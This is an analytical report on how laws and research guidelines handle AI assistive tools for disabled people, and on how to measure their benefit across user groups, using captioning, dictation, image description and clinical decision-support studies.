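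Phone dictation, video call captions and general image description apps will usually not meet the first condition. A specialised communication aid such as AVoz is more likely to meet it, because EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to compensate for a disability. But software that plays no part in diagnosis, treatment or monitoring the body generally falls into the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. Makers also generally certify their own electric wheelchairs, so even AI that stops a wheelchair at a kerb may not be high-risk under the Act.

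Hearing aids do need outside assessment. Whether the AI inside one is high-risk depends partly on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Under the amendment, AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that makes speech clearer in a noisy restaurant looks like user assistance. Its maker could argue that its failure would endanger nobody, but a user who relies on it to hear traffic might argue that it would endanger them.

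The law also treats a system as high-risk if its use is on a list. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, the list includes hiring, education, credit scoring and emotion recognition. An app that tells a blind person whether the person opposite looks angry might therefore be high-risk, while an app that reads out medicine labels probably is not, even though a mistake about a dose could do far more damage.

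A system that scores recorded job interviews would also be on the list, and employers will use it on applicants who stutter, among others. So the Act does more for disabled people when somebody else uses AI to judge them than when they use it themselves. This makes some sense because a job applicant can't choose another system, while the user of a dictation app often can. But that reason is weaker for people who have no other way to be understood.

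Makers unsure whether their product counts as high-risk have only limited help so far. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of what should and should not qualify, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that they do not specify types of device.

### When the EU rules start to apply

The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products.

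The main reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Some systems will have longer to comply. If a company has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

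The Commission may also narrow the duties on products before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases. It could limit the duty to report performance for specific groups, so makers of medical devices may never have to meet that duty in its present form.

### Rules for health tools

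In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA recommended that companies applying to sell an AI-enabled medical device report how well it works for relevant subgroups, for example by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease. It also suggested using a model card to tell users these results.

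FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions and delay when the agency reviews its product. The guidance matters less for communication aids, because powered aids for people who cannot communicate in the usual ways are generally exempt from review before sale. Their makers therefore usually submit no application in which they could report differences between user groups.

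Another US rule, HTI-1, covers software that advises clinicians. The Department of Health and Human Services completed it in December 2023, and its provisions on decision tools took effect in January 2025. It applies to developers of certified electronic health record systems who supply tools that predict something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis. These developers must let users see 31 facts about each tool, including how its developer tested it for fairness and the results. A hospital can then ask whether a tool that works well on average also works for its own patients. But developers can choose their own measure of fairness, so two tools may be impossible to compare.

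In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, often called the model card requirements, as part of a deregulation package, HTI-5. The rule had been in effect for less than a year, so there had been little time to learn whether clinicians used the information or whether it changed what hospitals bought.

Medical researchers have their own reporting guidelines, which many journals expect authors to follow:

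- *TRIPOD+AI Statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies of models that diagnose patients or predict their health. Its 27-item checklist includes performance, with confidence intervals, for key subgroups. A confidence interval is a range that shows how uncertain a figure is.
- CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) covers randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI. It added 14 items to an existing checklist, including one on analysing the system's errors. None of the additions makes results by group compulsory, although the original checklist asks researchers to report any subgroup analyses they carry out.
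- STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025), covers health data sets and their use. Researchers should identify in advance the groups who may be at risk of harm, and then report how well the system works for each.

TRIPOD+AI has the clearest request for results by group, but it would not normally cover a study of captions or dictation. CONSORT-AI would cover a randomised trial of a communication aid. Such a trial could measure benefit directly, because it compares people who have the tool with people who have something else, but researchers could follow the whole checklist and still publish only the average result.

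### The case against mandates

Opponents of binding rules argue that compliance costs too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only provided more time. That criticism is of the whole Act, but the cost argument is especially strong for assistive devices because many have few buyers.

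If a proper test of how well a product works for each user group costs €50,000, a company with a million customers pays five cents per customer, while a maker of communication aids with 500 customers pays €100 per customer. The maker may have to raise its price or drop the product. Its users may have no alternative, so a rule meant to protect the least-helped group could leave them worse off.

Lawmakers have responded to this mainly by reducing paperwork. Under the amendment, small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for their technical file, and the quality management duties take account of a company's size. This helps, but it doesn't reduce the cost of finding speakers with cerebral palsy and paying them for their time. Shared test collections such as the Speech Accessibility Project do more to reduce that cost, because one organisation recruits the speakers and many developers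 can use the recordings.

Lawmakers could also scale the duty to the number of users. A company that sells dictation to the general public has more user groups to test and more money for testing than a firm that serves people with one diagnosis. The EU Act instead sorts systems mainly by product type and use, so its rules can cover a specialised medical device but not a dictation tool with millions of users.

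The objection is weaker against requiring disclosure than against requiring a certain level of accuracy. Condado could truthfully have written "tested on one speaker with cerebral palsy" at no cost, and a large company could write "not tested on people with speech disorders". Such statements warn buyers and make it embarrassing for a rich company to skip the test, though they don't improve the tool. An accuracy requirement could, as described above, lead a company to withdraw an imperfect tool from people who would have benefited from it.

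The other main objection is privacy. To report results for disabled people, a developer has to know who is disabled, and many people have good reason to keep that to themselves. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. Accessibility Standards Canada notes that disability data are so distinctive that others can easily identify the person, so it asks for stronger protection.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing on consenting volunteers instead of labelling their customers. Where that won't work, the EU amendment allows them to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would not do. They must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or no longer need them. The permission now extends to systems that are not high-risk, which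 include most assistive AI, but the EU states that the permission does not oblige developers to look for bias.

If these safeguards keep the data inside the company, outside researchers can't use the data to check its results. Collections from consenting volunteers also avoid this problem, so they are the better basis for any rule that requires public results.

The table sets out the position in December 2026. Some of these instruments also call for monitoring after release.

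| Instrument | Who reports | Which groups | To whom | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-ASC-6.2:2025 | Organisations that adopt it | People with disabilities; no list of types | Not specified | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulation requires it |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Intended users or subjects, "when appropriate" | Deployers | Binding from December 2027 (listed uses) or August 2028 (products) |
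| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Intended users or subjects | Regulators and assessment bodies | Binding from the same dates |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | Companies applying to sell AI medical devices | Relevant subgroups, such as age, sex, race and severity | FDA and users | Voluntary |
| US HTI-1 rule | Developers of certified health record software | Chosen by the developer | Users of the software | Binding from January 2025; withdrawal proposed December 2025 |
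| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers studying prediction models | Key subgroups | Readers | Voluntary, though journals may require it |
| CONSORT-AI | Researchers running randomised trials | Any subgroups they analyse | Readers | Voluntary, though journals may require it |
| STANDING Together | Creators and users of health data sets | Groups at risk of harm, chosen in advance | Data users and readers | Voluntary |

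## Choosing a measure of help

Most of these rules let developers decide what to measure. A company that has to report "performance" for each group could count wrong words, completed tasks or people harmed, and each count may rank a different group last. Accuracy is the easiest to measure, but preserved meaning, task success, effort and harm are closer to what users care about.

### Accuracy and preserved meaning

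Once someone has typed a correct transcript, a computer can score any number of speech recognisers against it, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. But a lower error rate matters only if it helps users, and *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) questions whether users can reliably tell a recogniser with an average error rate of 5% from one with an average of 10%.

Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, compared error rates with viewers' opinions of live television captions. They recruited 216 regular caption users in the US, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to watch short clips and rate the captions from 1 to 7. Each of the 70 clips had two sets of captions. One was the set originally broadcast, probably produced by human captioners in most cases, and the other came from an automatic system provided by a supplier to US broadcasters.

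The automatic captions had about half the word error rate of the other set (17.2% against 33.8%), but viewers rated the two almost equally when both appeared in time with the sound.

Because word error rate counts all errors equally, Thompson and colleagues also tried two measures that give serious errors more weight. ACE2 uses a language model to estimate how important each word is and how much the wrong word differs in meaning from the right one. For NER, trained evaluators grade each error as minor or major and also consider punctuation and speaker labels. The last two columns of the table show how closely each measure tracked viewers' ratings across the 70 clips, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

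| Measure | Better if | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions | Agreement with ratings, broadcast | Agreement with ratings, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | Lower | 33.8% | 17.2% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | Lower | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| NER | Higher | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Viewers' rating, no delay | Higher | 5.1 | 5.2 | | |

The two measures of meaning did no better than word error rate, which counts wrong words, and all three were much poorer guides to the quality of automatic captions than of human ones. Word error rate made the automatic captions look much better than viewers thought they were, while NER made them look slightly worse. So if students at one school get human captions and students at another get automatic ones, the difference in word error rate may be a poor guide to who can follow the lesson.

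None of the three measures includes delay, which viewers complained about most. The broadcast captions originally ran about eight and a half seconds late on average. With that delay restored, their rating fell from 5.1 to 3.7, while automatic captions with a typical two-second delay still scored 4.8. Hard-of-hearing viewers rated the late broadcast captions about two points lower than the same captions shown on time. Deaf viewers minded less, probably because fewer of them listen to the sound while they read. A test of accuracy alone would not show this difference between groups.

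Other scores of meaning, such as BERTScore and SeMaScore, turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "I'm freezing" can then score well as a transcript of "I am very cold". *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cautions that researchers developed these scores mainly on typical speech and have not thoroughly tested them on dysarthric speech. The scores are also hard to interpret, since few people know what a similarity of 0.83 would mean in a conversation. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) propose a way to convert them into something like an error rate.

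People may also disagree about which transcript is correct. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI*, people who stutter want more control over whether a transcript keeps their repetitions and pauses. A recogniser that deletes every repetition scores much better against a tidied transcript than against a word-for-word one. Testers should ask the speakers which version they want before scoring the recogniser.

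Accuracy is still worth reporting, if only for comparison with earlier work. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a captioning study, reported word error rates for that reason and added accuracy ratings from deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. Reporting both is a reasonable minimum for a captioning tool.

### Task success and effort

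Task success means that the user got what they wanted. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring it for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the devices and apps that people use alongside or instead of speech. A tester could ask someone to order food or a drink and check what arrives. If "I want ice cream" came out as "I want I scream", the person would still get ice cream at a dessert counter, despite the 50% word error rate. But someone who wanted coffee without milk would get the wrong drink if the device said "coffee with milk", although only one word is wrong.

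The choice of task affects the result. Researchers often ask AAC users to copy set phrases, which makes errors easy to count, but in ordinary life people put their own thoughts into words. Frisch and colleagues suggest letting participants write freely and including words that are hard for software to predict, such as names. Otherwise a system can do well in the laboratory but fail in everyday conversation, such as when a user introduces a friend.

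*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between accuracy and task success in one app. The app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions. Twenty blind and low-vision people used it for two weeks in late 2024 and kept a diary of what they wanted from it. The researchers checked 551 diary entries against the photographs and found no invented details in 91.8% of the descriptions. The participants also asked 626 follow-up questions, often because they needed a particular detail or wanted a label read out in full. The app answered 22.2% of these questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%.

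Someone who tested only the descriptions would have concluded that the app made almost no errors. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so these rates should not be applied to current products. But a newer model could also be better at describing a kitchen shelf than at reading the cooking time on a packet, and testers will find out only if they ask the questions that users ask.

Two people can complete the same task with very different amounts of time and effort. Frisch and colleagues note that people speak at over 150 words per minute, while some AAC users manage about two. Some select every letter with a single switch, which they operate with a hand, a blink or a puff of air. For these users, testers can count switch presses per word, measure time spent on corrections, or do both. They can also measure mental effort with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, in which people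 rate how demanding a task was.

Measuring effort instead of accuracy can reverse a judgement about a new feature. Suppose an app predicts whole sentences. A right prediction saves 30 switch presses, and one user needs 15 presses to undo a wrong one, so the feature saves that user effort if more than one prediction in three is right. For a second user, who needs 60 presses to undo a mistake, more than two in three must be right. If half the predictions are right for both users, the feature saves the first about 8 presses per prediction on average and adds 15 for the second.

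### Harm when the system is wrong

The best recent figures on harm come from the American Foundation for the Blind, a US charity. Between July and October 2025, it surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI, 1,070 of them with a disability or health condition (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Quagmire*). *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) analyses the answers from people who used AI to describe images or produce captions. One question was whether the AI had made a mistake that hurt them.

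| Tool | Group | Users | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image description | Blind and low-vision | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Image description | Sighted, with or without another disability | 332 | 29 | 9% |
| Captions | Deaf and hard-of-hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% (published as 15%) |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 315 | 14 | 4% |

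Hanuschock and Silverman give 15% for hearing people with other disabilities, but 57 of 473 is 12%. The order of the groups is the same with either figure. The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users is based on only 13 people, so it is much less certain than the one for blind users.

Some of the mistakes were serious. One person wrote that "one skipped word almost killed my dog". Captions gave another person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. A third avoided major errors on a tax return only by checking the AI's reading of the form with a human.

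Since sighted users can check the original, equal error rates can still do unequal harm. Imagine that an app misreads 10 labels in every 100 for everyone. A sighted user notices nine of the mistakes, and a blind user notices three. The sighted user then acts on one wrong label and the blind user on seven. More generally:

harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors not noticed × average cost of an unnoticed error

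A test of accuracy covers only the second of these four terms. The survey covers all four together, so it can't show which one caused the difference. The number of uses probably explains part of it, since people who use a tool more often have more chances to encounter a bad mistake. Among blind and low-vision users, 51% had images described at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman also suggest that blind users more often rely on the tool for important matters, such as medical and financial documents.

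The survey may both overstate and understate the problem. Its respondents were mostly White and unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree, and it left out people who had tried AI and given up. It also counted only mistakes that people eventually discovered, so it would miss a case where a blind person never learns that the app misread a bill.

Users do have ways of catching errors. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one person describes scanning a tin's barcode and then checking whether the AI also identifies the contents as beans. Another calls a human volunteer when the AI gives odd answers about money or a document. Participants interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) found errors most easily when they already knew something about the subject. One of the survey's respondents asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication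 and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That mistake was easy to spot because the tube contained a cream, not tablets.

A believable mistake is much harder to catch. The AI answers in the diary study included mistakes such as 100 mg for 200 mg, and 34.6% of the answers about text and graphics contained at least one error. The blind participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) checked the AI less often when it read text than when it described a scene or located an object. The two studies used different tools, so the comparison is rough, but people may check least where mistakes are most common.

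Participants in the diary study gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy". They typically gave low ratings after checking an answer straight away and finding it wrong. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people who believed a recogniser were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. When a less important answer is wrong, some people blame their own photograph.

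Ratings of trust and satisfaction are therefore poor substitutes for checking the answers, and may even be higher in a group that the AI serves worse. In the survey, disabled users thought AI image descriptions were slightly more accurate than nondisabled users did, although blind users reported far more harm. Complaints have the same weakness, since a company may receive the fewest from the people least able to notice its mistakes.

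Testers should at least count wrong answers separately from refusals, because a user who gets a wrong answer may not look for help elsewhere, as they would after a refusal. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* suggests also reporting a "harmful hallucination rate", which would cover only invented output that could hurt someone.

### Benefit and the benefit gap

All these measures describe how a group fares with the system. To find out whether the system helps, testers have to subtract how the group would fare without it. For a group g, the benefit b(g) is:

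b(g) = outcome with the system − outcome with the best alternative

The benefit gap is the largest b(g) minus the smallest. If lower numbers are better, as with error rates or switch presses, the subtraction used to calculate b(g) is reversed, so a positive benefit always means an improvement.

In this invented example, the outcome is the share of everyday tasks that people complete. Members of group D have a human captioner until their employer replaces the captioner with software.

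| Group | Best alternative | With the system | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| C | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| D | 98% | 88% | −10 points |

Among groups A, B and C, B has the lowest success rate with the system but gains the most from it. C does slightly better than B but gains almost nothing. The benefit gap among the three is 30 − 2 = 28 points. A developer who looked only at the results with the system would think that B and C had much the same problem.

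Adding group D raises the gap to 30 − (−10) = 40 points. Members of D failed 2 tasks in 100 without the system and fail 12 with it. A report on accuracy would still list D among the successes, because its success rate with the system is the second highest of the four. If the groups are equal in size, the average success rate across all four rises from about 68% to 75%, and the employer could truthfully announce an improvement.

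A report should include all three columns, not just benefit, because readers need them to decide which group's problems to work on first. Group B still fails four tasks in ten, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off might reasonably work on B's problems before C's.

The outcome can also include harm. Suppose a blind person has 100 questions about letters and packages. An app answers 80 correctly, declines 10 and gets 10 wrong in ways the person doesn't notice. A volunteer, who is not always free, would answer 60 correctly and none wrongly. Counting correct answers alone, the app's benefit is +20. If each unnoticed error does as much damage as w correct answers do good, the benefit becomes:

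b = (80 − 10w) − 60 = 20 − 10w

The app is worth having if w is below 2, which is probably true for shampoo bottles but not for doses of medicine. Testers can publish the value of w at which the benefit disappears rather than settle on one w for everyone. Users can then decide which side of that value their own tasks fall on.

### What to compare the system with

The best alternative is often harder to measure than the system. Nadrchal and colleagues measured it for the Czech teenager by asking assistants and strangers to transcribe the same recordings as the recogniser. Most tests of speech recognition only compare one recogniser with another, so they don't show whether either is better than a patient listener.

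Group D lost out because the employer took the captioner away. If the employer had offered the software as an extra, the group's members could have ignored it whenever the captioner was there, and their benefit would have been around zero or above. Testers therefore need to know whether a system will add to people's existing help or replace it.

They also need to count how often that help is available. Suppose the captioner attends only one meeting in four, and group D can follow just 20% of what matters in the others. Without the software, group D then follows an average of 0.25 × 98 + 0.75 × 20 = 39.5%, so software that delivers 88% in every meeting has a benefit of +48.5 points. For people with a full-time captioner, the same software is a loss of 10 points. A fair test would cover a typical week, including the hours when nobody is there to help.

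The American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked caption users to compare AI captions with human ones. Human captions were better according to 64%, while 22% thought the two were equally good and 14% preferred AI. Disabled users were slightly more likely than nondisabled users to prefer human captions (67% to 60%). These figures are of limited use because they mostly reflect the opinions of people who can hear. Only 54 of the 842 caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, and Hanuschock and Silverman don't report that group's preference separately.

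The survey result also seems to conflict with the television experiment, in which viewers rated automatic captions as highly as broadcast ones and preferred the automatic ones once the usual delays were included. The results probably differ because survey respondents were recalling human captions in general, while Thompson and colleagues showed people live television captions that had many missing passages and often arrived late.

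### When a professional uses the AI

Some of the clearest measurements of benefit come from AI that advises doctors and social workers. Researchers can compare a professional's decisions with and without the AI, then see whether different groups of patients or children gain equally. They can use the same method for captions or image description, but the results don't carry over directly because the people who might benefit from the advisory AI are usually not the ones using it.

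Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Each doctor diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was about equally accurate on light and dark skin.

On the eight main diseases, the share of cases in which a doctor's first choice was right rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but the relative improvement was a third for dermatologists and more than two thirds for primary-care doctors. A report could therefore call the benefit equal or very unequal from the same data. Giving each group's figures before and after avoids this ambiguity.

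Without the AI, primary-care doctors were about three points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With the AI, that gap grew by five points. Accuracy on dark skin still improved, but by a rough calculation it rose about 6 points, compared with about 11 on light skin. Groh and colleagues found no statistically significant widening of the gap among dermatologists. They suggest that the AI prompted doctors to consider diseases they couldn't rule out, and that primary-care doctors know less about what to rule out on dark skin.

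An AI that was equally accurate across groups thus produced unequal benefits, though only with some of its users. When the researchers reversed the order of the three buttons for accepting or rejecting a suggestion, dermatologists' final accuracy also changed by 12 points, more than the AI itself had added. Testing the model without its interface therefore does not measure the accuracy patients will get.

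This was a simulation with one photograph per case, and diagnosing from a photograph is harder than examining a patient. Later reviews have not settled who gains when a doctor and an AI work together, because each covers only one of the two. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of how well doctors and medical students diagnose light and dark skin, but did not consider AI's help. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combined 18 studies of the AI systems and found that they still tend to be more accurate on lighter skin.

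A newer chatbot experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, a gain of about 18 points for each.

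The benefit gap was therefore close to zero, although the man's care remained about 15 points worse. This doesn't overturn the dermatology result, because the study used only one medical case, with 25 doctors for each patient, and could easily have missed a modest difference in benefit. It also had no control group of doctors who reconsidered the case without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

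Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to people after a decision instead of whether the decision was correct. In a Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For families chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care. For the other families, they worked without the score. The researchers used hospital records to see how the 4,681 children in the trial fared.

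Children whose families were in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result alone falls slightly short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved, and that result met the threshold.

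Girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children appeared to gain the most. The differences in harm between them and other children shrank by an estimated 50 to 80%, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how a statistics program handled the calculation. They argue that, given the data, the differences are still unlikely to have widened for girls, Hispanic children or low-income children. They are more cautious about Black children, who made up about 4% of the sample. The tool seems to have helped children overall and probably didn't help disadvantaged children less.

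The trial also shows why measuring help by one outcome may not be enough. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children at similar risk, but with the score they investigated both groups at similar rates. Measuring help only by hospital records would have missed that benefit, though the comparison included few Black children.

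People often assume that AI helps weaker performers most. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, reviewed studies in which doctors looked for broken bones on X-rays and found support for this. Trainees and emergency doctors generally gained more from AI than specialists did. The benefit also depended on the bone, with clear gains for hips and much less reliable results for the spine.

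Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no such pattern among 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. After adjustment for chance variation, the half who gained most reduced their error by an average of 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, while the other half increased theirs by 0.36. Neither years of experience nor skill without the AI reliably predicted who would gain. The AI's mistakes mattered more, since radiologists tended to do worse when its prediction was wrong. Both findings can be true, because this study included only radiologists, while the fracture studies also included doctors with much less training.

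Yu and colleagues also showed how easily researchers can mistake regression to the mean for a benefit to weaker performers. A radiologist who has bad luck with one set of X-rays will look weak, and will probably do better next time with or without help. When the researchers used the same X-rays to measure both a radiologist's starting skill and their improvement, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. When they used separate X-rays, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

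The same thing could happen in a test of assistive AI. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to complete ten tasks unaided, puts the 20 lowest scorers in a "severe difficulty" group and then gives everyone the tool. Some of those 20 were having a bad day, so the group's score will tend to rise even if the tool does nothing. The developer can avoid this by forming the groups from a diagnosis or an earlier assessment, or by using one set of tasks to sort people and another to measure the benefit.

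## Choosing the groups and finding the people

Before testers can calculate a benefit gap, they have to choose the groups. They can divide users by diagnosis, severity, which everyday functions they find difficult, or several traits at once. A tool's benefits can look fairly even under one grouping and very uneven under another.

The speech recogniser that Nguyen and colleagues entered in the 2026 competition is an example. They took Parakeet, a public recogniser from the chipmaker Nvidia, retrained it on about 950 hours of speech from the Speech Accessibility Project, and tested it on people whose speech was not in the training data. The table gives character error rates before and after retraining.

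| Grouped by | Group | Speakers | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% | 37% |
| | ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 42% |
| | Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% | 52% |
| | Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% | 58% |
| | Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% | 58% |
| Severity | Mild | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| | Moderate | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
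| | Severe | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| | Very severe | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The two halves of the table are not exactly comparable, because the severity figures come from a simpler version of the recogniser, tested on more speakers and only on sentences absent from its training data. Even so, error rates differ much more by severity than by diagnosis. After retraining, the worst diagnosis has less than twice the error rate of the best, while the very severe group has 16 times the rate of the mild group.

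### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is the easiest trait to ask about. Speech therapists have precise names for kinds of dysarthria, but few patients know them, whereas most people with Parkinson's disease know they have it. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason the Speech Accessibility Project recruits by diagnosis. Results by diagnosis are also easy to use, because a charity for people with ALS, for example, can look up the figure for its members.

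That figure may be a poor guide for any one of them. In an early test on 42 people with Parkinson's disease, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues found an average word error rate of 23.7% on new sentences. Twenty-five people had rates below that average, 15 had rates between it and about 50%, and the other two had rates of 67% and 93%, which made the recogniser useless to them.

Differences between diagnoses can also come from the test. The project gives people with Down syndrome shorter sentences with simpler words than it gives people with Parkinson's disease. This makes recording easier, but part of any difference between the two groups may then be due to what they read. Testers can check this by comparing results on sentences of similar length and difficulty.

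### Severity

Grouping users by severity shows whom the tool still fails. Retraining helped the very severe group most, removing about 21 errors per 100 characters, compared with only half an error for the mild group. Yet the recogniser still gets almost a third of the very severe group's characters wrong.

Some of this spread comes from how the groups were defined. Nguyen and colleagues had no clinical ratings for these groups, so they sorted speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. Speakers whom one recogniser transcribes poorly will often get poor results from another. People also can't tell which group they belong to unless they have run Whisper on their own voice.

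Clinical ratings avoid this problem, but the result depends on what the clinician rates. In the project's first release, which covered only Parkinson's disease, therapists scored recordings from 1 (within normal limits) to 7. For intelligibility (how easily listeners understand the words), 76% of recordings were within normal limits and 1.5% were severe. For monotonous pitch, only 18% were within normal limits. According to *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026), intelligibility ratings in a later release with over 500 speakers and five diagnoses still leaned heavily towards minimal loss, while naturalness ratings were more evenly spread. Intelligibility is more relevant to a speech recogniser, but testers who use it will find few severe cases.

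Severity scales also differ between studies. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) classes speech as mildly affected at 85 to 94% intelligibility, moderately affected at 70 to 84% and severely affected below 70%. Of the 31 collections with dysarthric speakers in *CANDOR*, only 15 record severity. They use five kinds of clinical measure, plus estimates by computer models, and nobody has validated a way to convert between them. The same speaker may be rated "severe" in one report and "moderate" in another, so a report should state its scale and cut-offs.

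Grouping users by severity alone does not show why a system fails. Moure and colleagues found that error rates rose most steeply with severity for people with cerebral palsy and Down syndrome. A developer who saw results only by severity would not know which kinds of speech to collect more of.

### Functional need

The Royal Society wants national statistics bodies to ask people what they have difficulty doing, not only whether they identify as disabled. Many older people don't identify as disabled, even when they can no longer hear or walk well. Health records are also limited as a way to group people, because they describe a person's medical condition but not their surroundings.

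The Royal Society recommends questions from the Washington Group, a United Nations body on disability statistics. The short version has six questions on vision, hearing, mobility, cognition, self-care and communication. People answer each on a scale from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". By 2023, 70 countries had at least one census or household survey that used the short version.

For a speech tool, functional questions can reveal problems that neither diagnosis nor severity would. Suppose two people with cerebral palsy have equally clear speech, and a dictation app makes ten errors per 100 words for both. One corrects the errors on a keyboard in a minute. The other can't use a keyboard and has to correct them by voice, with the same recogniser that made them, so the app helps this person much less.

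The Washington Group wrote its six questions for population surveys, and they are too coarse for testing an assistive tool. The question on communication covers both understanding other people and being understood by them, and none of the six asks about typing. Testers would do better to write a few questions specific to the tool. For dictation, they could ask whether strangers understand the person's speech, and whether the person can type corrections and read the screen. Grouping people by function may also hide causes, since people can be hard to understand for very different reasons.

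### Combinations with language, race, sex or age

Speech tools could fail people who belong to two or more groups at once, as face software did in *Gender Shades*, but testers rarely have the data to find out. *CANDOR* combines 61 collections in 17 languages. It sorts the dysarthric speakers into a grid of 15 languages by six types of condition, and 57 of the 90 cells are empty. Of the 166 speakers with Down syndrome, 165 speak English, and 694 of the 695 with Parkinson's disease speak a European language.

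Gaps like these can make a comparison meaningless. All 106 Spanish speakers have Parkinson's disease, and all 75 Mandarin speakers have cerebral palsy. If a recogniser did worse in Mandarin, nobody could tell from these data whether the language or the condition was responsible.

The Speech Accessibility Project records participants' race, sex and age but releases these details only as totals, to protect participants. An outside developer can therefore test whether a recogniser works worse for people with ALS, but not whether it works worse for Black people with ALS. The project could run that test itself and publish only the results. Its competition already has hidden test sets, although Nguyen and colleagues received only overall scores.

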